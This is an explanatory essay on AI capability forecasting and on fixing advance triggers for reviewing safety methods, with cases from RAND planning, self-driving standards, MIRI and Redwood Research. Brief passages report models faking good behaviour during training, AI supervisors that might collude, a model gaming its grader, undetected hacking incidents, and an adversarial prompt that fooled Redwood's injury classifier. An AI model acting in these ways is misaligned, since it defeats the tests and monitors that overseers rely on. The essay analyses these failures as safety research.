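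Forecasters who use the trend can also be too cautious about it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the best 50 percent horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress looked faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Todd's forecast, a similar compromise between the old trend and the new one, was also too low.

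### When models outgrow the tasks

Testers can locate a model's horizon only if they have tasks that it passes and tasks that it fails. According to The Decoder, METR had 228 tasks when it tested Mythos Preview, but only five would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR gave no precise estimates above that length. A model with a 70 percent chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five about one time in six, and its result would then look the same as a perfect model's.

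The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress. Understanding AI reported that one of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy" on Twitter. METR (2026) also found that choosing a different reasonable curve could lower a recent model's 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent or double its 80 percent horizon.

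The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the trend and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while systematic errors in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

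A tenfold increase in task length may also add different amounts of difficulty at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model could move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range without improving unusually fast. This cannot explain the rapid growth in 2026, though, because the best models had already passed five hours.

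Testers can add longer tasks, as METR did in November, but this changes the measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but that models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An earlier note by METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The software trend is therefore a weak guide to when AI could take over a whole job.

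### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. The scenario predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. AI was also speeding up programmers at AI companies less than the scenario assumed. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the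 early 2030s.

Grading the forecast also revealed an error in the graph of time horizons published with the scenario. Real progress was at 66 percent of the pace shown by the graph's curve, but 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the model. A forecaster who keeps only a graph may later be unable to distinguish the model's prediction from an error in the graph.

In early 2025, Greenblatt thought 8-hour horizons were plausible by August, but they did not arrive by then. Todd judged that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

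The errors in economic forecasts depend on what was being predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But output and employment in the wider economy have not changed much, as Todd and most other forecasters predicted. People who expected AI with high benchmark scores to quickly affect national statistics were too early.

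Timing may explain part of the apparent tendency of forecasts to underestimate AI progress. If a model passes a year-end forecast in September, critics can already call the forecast too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until the year ends. Todd's scorecard has this problem because it was drawn up in October, but the 2022 benchmark forecasts do not if their dates have passed.

### Revisions, scores and room to measure

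The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year, which makes its revisions unusually easy to follow. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved slightly earlier in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had previously given such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

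Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of a fault, since they would happen by chance one time in four under a two-sided sign test. The November forecast was also about a different milestone from the April one. Forecasters who want others to be able to check their forecasts should give a date for the same milestone in every update, even after they come to prefer another milestone.

Forecasters should also separate new evidence from changes to the method. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date about six months closer, much as an add-factor would. A new version of METR's test, which showed a faster trend, also moved the date closer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear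 which horizon, if any, corresponded to automated coding. The group began to use other evidence, including how much AI speeds up programmers.

The November revision had a more worrying cause. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. One surprise of that size does not refute a model, but if forecasters logged the probability it gave to each outcome, they could soon tell whether such surprises happen more often than it predicts.

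Forecasters who are accurate over one year may not be accurate over ten. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it could not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Forecasters could score their predictions separately at, say, three months, one year and five years, and compare each score with that of a simple trend extrapolation. The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030.

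Long-range questions also need an outcome that someone other than the forecasters can check. LEAP asked whether, before 2100, most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which it defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened is closer to 2057. But the panellists' own agreement will decide the outcome, so a shared mistake would count as a correct forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute had already corrected a report that presented forecasts of what panellists would say as ordinary probabilities.

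Testers could publish how many tasks they have at each length beyond the best model's horizon. When that number gets close to zero, a flat score may only mean that the test has run out of hard tasks. Testers would then need to add harder tasks and run several older models on both the old and new sets, so that forecasters can still score predictions they made using the old set.

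## Setting triggers in advance and deciding what to do when one is reached

A trigger is a result, fixed in advance, that requires a community to review a method or stop using it. Electricity planners had no trigger when they cut their national forecast thirteen years in a row, so nobody was required to re-examine the trend line behind it. To set a trigger, a team has to find an assumption that its method depends on and decide what people would observe if that assumption were failing. The team then chooses a threshold for that observation, a date for checking, and a person outside the team to judge.

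### Finding the assumptions that matter

In the late 1980s, RAND was helping the US Army plan thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends, which works badly when the world may change abruptly. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) described an alternative that starts from the assumptions in an existing plan.

Planners list those assumptions and pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would make the plan fail or, for a method, make the results useless for their purpose. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. For each assumption they pick out, the planners choose a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption weakening. They also choose shaping actions to protect the assumption and hedging actions to prepare for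 its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the report, explains the steps with the example of a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes warm weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action. If the car has been unreliable, asking a neighbour in advance to lend another is a hedging action. The plan may also rest on an assumption the planner never thinks to check, such as that the guest eats seafood.

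Unstated assumptions like the one about seafood are the hardest to find. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list with a note that it includes every assumption the planners could think of, because outsiders will often add something obvious. In late 2000, his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished.

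A signpost also has to be clear. Dewar and colleagues imagined a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. They thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not prove the change had happened, so planners would have to judge how many instances were enough. If planners decide this only after the evidence arrives, they can always ask for one more instance. It is better to fix a number beforehand, even a somewhat arbitrary one, provided that reaching it leads to a review and not to automatic abandonment.

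There is little evidence that plans made this way turn out better. Dewar and colleagues accepted that no short-term test could prove that they do. They proposed asking planners whether they found the procedure useful, and by that measure called it a success. This is weak evidence, since Delphi's users also found Delphi useful. Dewar later reported that a typical application uncovers one or two hidden assumptions, which is better evidence, but only that the procedure finds assumptions.

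The table applies the idea to three methods in AI safety. The thresholds are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

| Load-bearing assumption | Observable sign | Trigger | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interpretability tool finds flaws that simpler tools miss | Planted flaws found by auditors with the tool and without it | The tool adds fewer than 2 finds in 20 | One year after work starts | A team that does not build the tool |
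| A model behaves in use as it does in tests | Misconduct in monitored use, compared with a published forecast | More than twice the forecast rate | Three months after release | An outside evaluator who can read the logs |
| Models are too limited to cause a catastrophe | Success on long tasks that earlier models failed | Half of the tasks passed | Before each release | An evaluator whom the developer cannot dismiss |

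Google DeepMind's interpretability team came close to setting a trigger in advance. It asked what new things sparse autoencoders could do, and made work on them a lower priority after seeing the results.

### How self-driving car companies watch their assumptions

Engineers who build self-driving cars have a more exact version of a signpost. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a car is safe for a given use. In an example from Koopman (2021), the main claim is that the car avoids pedestrians. This rests on smaller claims that the car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't avoid them by steering.

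UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to monitor the claims in their safety cases with safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one of those claims. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct its argument. A camera's rate of missed pedestrians, say 1 percent, becomes an indicator only once someone works out how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. By the same standard, a developer who wants to use an AI model's alignment score as an indicator has to name the claim the score supports and the score at which that claim fails.

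Setting a trigger for rare events takes some arithmetic. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. Koopman and Kane point out that a single incident does not refute the claim, since it may be the one the company budgeted for. If the true rate equals the budget, a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres has a 26 percent chance of two or more incidents but only a 2 percent chance of four or more, so four is a reasonable trigger if the company wants few false alarms. But if the true rate is three times the budget, the fleet still has only a 35 percent chance of reaching four, so the company would probably miss the problem and people would be hurt while it waited.

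For this reason, UL 4600 requires companies to track leading indicators, such as how often a car's emergency systems switch on unexpectedly, as well as lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. A leading indicator helps only if it predicts harm, so the standard recommends comparing its predictions with later incidents, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). A car company that finds a violation can match its response to the risk, for example by lowering the cars' speed, keeping them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

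A claim can also fail while its indicator stays normal. Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor the other indicators, including one that raises an alarm when a serious loss occurs without any lower-level warning. Anthropic's hacking incidents of 2026 would have triggered it, because the audit before release had given no sign of such serious misconduct. The company would then have had to repair its tests as well as its model. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, present their scheme as initial work and have no data on whether it prevents crashes.

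### What one flag is worth

Suppose that one method in five is broken, and that a check flags 80 percent of broken methods and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Out of 100 methods:

| | Broken | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of 24 flagged methods, 16 (two-thirds) are broken, compared with about 5 percent of methods that pass.

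Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before the check, the odds that a method is broken are 1 to 4. A flag is eight times as likely for a broken method as for a sound one (0.8/0.1), so it raises the odds to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags the method, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a 94 percent chance that it is broken. If the method passes the second check, the chance falls to 31 percent, still above the initial 20 percent.

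What to do at two chances in three depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the method is broken, K the cost of keeping a broken method and D the cost of dropping a sound one. Stopping is the better choice if

p × K > (1 − p) × D

After one flag, p is 2/3, so stopping makes sense unless D is more than twice K. Often nobody knows D and K precisely enough to tell, and a second test does little harm compared with either mistake.

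| Result | Chance that the method is broken | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 67% | Run a second test, and claim less for the method until the result is in |
| A flag, then a pass | 31% | Keep the method for the uses it passed, perhaps with less funding |
| Two independent flags | 94% | Stop, or fund a small group if losing a sound method would be very costly |

Narrowing the claim can also be a permanent response. An economist who doubts that a model is a good guide to policy can still use it to forecast the next quarter. Deciding whether to rely on a method is also separate from deciding whether to keep studying it. If a safety test has a two-in-three chance of being broken, a developer should not rely on it to justify releasing a dangerous model, but researchers still have good reason to keep working on the test.

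The probability that a flagged method is broken depends on how common broken methods are, which nobody knows. If one method in twenty is broken, a flagged method has a 30 percent chance of being broken, and if half are, the chance is 89 percent.

False alarms also accumulate, as they do in the cumulative-sum test that electricity planners could have used. A community that runs six independent checks, each with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, will flag 47 percent of its sound methods at least once. A second flag adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first. For example, if two tests use the same faulty data, their agreement may leave the odds close to 2 to 1.

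### Repairs that predict something new

A team whose method has been flagged will usually offer a repair. In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such repairs. He described a science as a research programme with a hard core of ideas that its members will not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Adjusting the belt is normal. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions prove correct, and degenerating if its adjustments only explain known failures.

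Two repairs to Newton's theory of gravity were good science because each gave astronomers a place to look. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the spot. Le Verrier later tried the same repair on Mercury and proposed a planet close to the sun, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it, and that failure was a useful warning about the theory. Chemists who gave phlogiston a negative weight had offered nothing comparable to look for.

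By this criterion, adding energy prices to Keynesian models to repair them deserved credit only for correct predictions about later shocks, since the modellers already knew about the 1973 oil shock.

A team can turn the criterion into a trigger by attaching to every repair a dated prediction that the unrepaired method would not have made. For example, someone outside the team would review the method after three repairs without a confirmed prediction.

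The number three cannot come from Lakatos, because his criterion has no time limit. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, nobody can use the criterion to decide when to quit, since a degenerating programme may always recover. Lakatos largely accepted this. He thought it was reasonable for scientists to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they kept an honest public record of its failures, and for journals and funders to refuse to publish or fund them. His criterion is a good way to track how a programme is doing, but a funder still has to choose the deadline.

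### A method dropped too early?

People who warn against quitting too soon usually cite the history of neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such networks cannot do certain tasks.

The simplest example is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ is at least 0. With one input on, the output must be 1, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ. But with both inputs on, the output must be 0, which requires the sum to be at most θ, so no choice of weights works.

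A network with one more layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers removed such limits, but they had an intuition, not a proof, that studying larger networks would be unproductive. At the time nobody had a good way to train those networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which provided one. Today's leading AI models are all neural networks.

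The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants and found that researchers and funders had begun to favour rival approaches before the book came out, and that several groups kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. The popular account, in which one book killed a promising field, is therefore only partly true. The book's warning was also largely correct. One-layer networks were too weak, and the computers of 1969 were much too slow for the large networks that later succeeded, so a funder who expected little from neural networks over the next ten years would have been right.

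The mistake was to treat a proof about single-layer neural networks as evidence against networks with many layers. A narrower claim and a smaller budget would have fit the evidence, and the field ended up with something like that by accident. This still did harm, because hardly anyone noticed for a decade that Paul Werbos had described how to apply backpropagation to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

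Neural networks are famous as an abandoned method because they came back, so they are weak evidence of how often communities quit too early.

### Two AI safety groups that judged their own work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI alignment groups, began a new research programme in 2017. Part of its aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, as a basis for AI systems that are easier to understand and direct. In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it would open a way into every basic problem of alignment. He also acknowledged that, for the moment, people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with little support from concrete demonstrations. By default, MIRI did not publish the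 results.

At the end of 2019, MIRI still saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, nearly four years into the project, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares could not tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. His reason for stopping anyway was that, if powerful AI may arrive soon, research that moves too slowly has failed even if it would eventually succeed.

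Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others looked for new approaches. In 2023, MIRI adopted a strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

MIRI once kept a scorecard that might have helped it notice the failure sooner. Each year its leaders predicted progress in several research areas on a scale from 1 to 5, then graded the results themselves. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) reports the results for 2015 to 2017 under both new and old headings. The predictions matched the grades exactly in 6 of 9 cases under the three new headings that have a record, and in 8 of 15 under the five old ones. MIRI pointed out that the regrouping made its predictions look better than they were. More seriously, the scorecard left out research that MIRI did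 not expect to publish soon, which probably included most of the programme that failed.

Redwood Research, a newer AI safety organisation, began a project in August 2021 that was much easier to judge. It took a language model that continued stories and tried to stop it from ever describing an injury, without making the stories noticeably worse. A second model, the classifier, rejected any continuation in which someone seemed to get hurt. Redwood's first goal, stated in advance, was that nobody should be able to find a prompt that gave the system a noticeable chance of describing an injury. It planned to offer a bounty for failures once its own staff could find no more.

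The main technique was adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool a model and developers train the model on them. Redwood Research published its first report in May 2022. By September, its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* had concluded that the project fell well short of its goal. The classifier still failed on some randomly sampled stories, and adversarial training had not made these failures rarer. Using the project's own search tools, a researcher needed about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1 percent. Redwood said its first report had been too positive and added a notice to it.

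Redwood Research also denied that the project had shown adversarial training to be useless. It said that its classifier was too small to learn from the examples, that most of those examples were borderline cases, and that the team had updated the model too rarely. Lawrence Klein defended his econometric model in much the same way in 1951. Redwood's defense is more convincing because Redwood named the changes that should help and moved to simpler tasks, which a computer could score, to test some of them.

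In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that a more theoretical form of adversarial training also made no progress. Redwood also worked on interpretability and devised a way to score explanations of what a model is doing. In late 2022 it applied the method to explanations that researchers had published over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris now thinks that Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all.

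Redwood took about 13 months to reach its verdict on the classifier, while MIRI took nearly four years to reach a verdict on its own work. A clear test probably helped Redwood, since anyone who could write a violent story could show that the classifier had failed. But MIRI was also attempting something much harder, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. Few groups publish a verdict against their own work, so the speed of these two is a poor guide to how quickly others notice failure.

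### Who should judge

MIRI and Redwood were honest about their failures, but in both cases the people who did the work also judged it. In other fields, a leading figure can delay a change of direction without meaning to. In a 2019 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested the old joke that science advances one funeral at a time. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders lived.

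After a leader died, former collaborators published less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the leader published about 8 percent more, drew on different earlier work, and had an unusually large share of their papers become highly cited. Few of the leaders had been able to block rivals directly through journals or grant committees, so the economists concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge them.

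The effect is real but modest, and new work can be highly cited even if the old methods were not broken. Still, the effect suggests that outsiders criticize a method least when it has a famous champion. A community that waits for volunteers may therefore hear too little criticism, which is a reason to name a judge in advance and pay for the work.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the whole field is judging itself by the wrong standard. He compares it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Bob works on an easier problem and has results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, the field fills with people like Bob, whether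 or not their work matters. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, but mostly assumes they are not.

In 2021, Redwood Research had already defended starting with easier problems. It argued that techniques that work on today's models may be early steps towards techniques for stronger ones, and that they give researchers a baseline for comparing more ambitious ideas. Redwood also wanted people to have some way of enforcing strict limits on the best models at every stage, which requires starting with the models that exist. Its own project supports starting with easier problems in one respect, because a modest problem exposed the method's weaknesses within about a year. MIRI chose the kind of hard problem that Wentworth prefers, and for years it could hardly tell whether it was making progress.

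Wentworth's complaint has some support within interpretability, though. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that researchers in the field tend to pick behaviour that is easy to explain, and often don't report how much of it their explanation covers. Greenblatt instead studied how small models choose between "is" and "was", because that choice greatly affects their accuracy. He found many minor rules with no simple summary.

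A trigger that counts papers or demonstrations would make the problem worse, because it would stop Alice's work and let Bob's continue. The trigger should instead be based on whether the work has reached the results that the team predicted, and whether those results bear on an assumption the work depends on. For interpretability, the share of a behaviour that an explanation covers would be a good quantity to track.

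Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community largely separate from the present one. They would bring fresh assumptions, but a separate community can also develop its own blind spots. An outside judge with no stake in the result may be easier to arrange than a separate community. The team, which knows the method best, could propose the trigger, and the judge could approve it before work starts and apply it on the agreed date. Redwood's planned bounty would have gone further by letting anyone act as judge.

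### When several methods share a weakness

Developers often answer doubts about one safety technique by adding others. This works well if the techniques fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time, as often as a single technique, if the failures always coincide.

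Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to the way companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In another, an AI model gives the ratings, following written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a more capable model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

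- AI capabilities become extremely advanced or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- a little bad training data causes misconduct in unrelated areas
- an answer is about as hard to judge as it is to produce
- models carry the lessons of training over to new situations in dangerous ways

The two techniques in which AI models do the supervising could also fail if those models collude.

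This is a theoretical exercise, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They chose the techniques and the conditions themselves, and a count of shared conditions does not show how likely any of them is. But simple arithmetic shows how much a shared weakness could matter. Suppose three techniques each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 percent of cases. If half of each technique's failures instead come from a single cause that disables all three at once, they fail together in about 5 percent of cases, fifty times as often. Adding a fourth technique with the same weakness leaves the figure at about 5 percent, while adding an independent one that also fails 10 percent of the time cuts it to about 0.5 percent.

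Separate triggers work badly when several teams rely on the same assumption. If one team finds that its model fakes good behaviour while people are rating it, that team reviews its technique, but the others carry on because their own triggers have not gone off. A common trigger would be tied to the shared assumption, in this case that a model's behaviour in training shows how it will behave afterwards. Evidence against that assumption would then oblige every team relying on it to review its method at once. The experiments in which OpenAI's o3 became more sensitive to its grader during training produced the kind of evidence that such a trigger could use.

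If the trigger is reached, the developer needs another technique to switch to. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alternatives in reserve, which planners at RAND would call a hedging action. One candidate is debate, where two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai think it could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, although the debaters might collude. Debate would need testing well before anyone had to depend on it, because in 2025 they knew of no highly capable general model trained with it.
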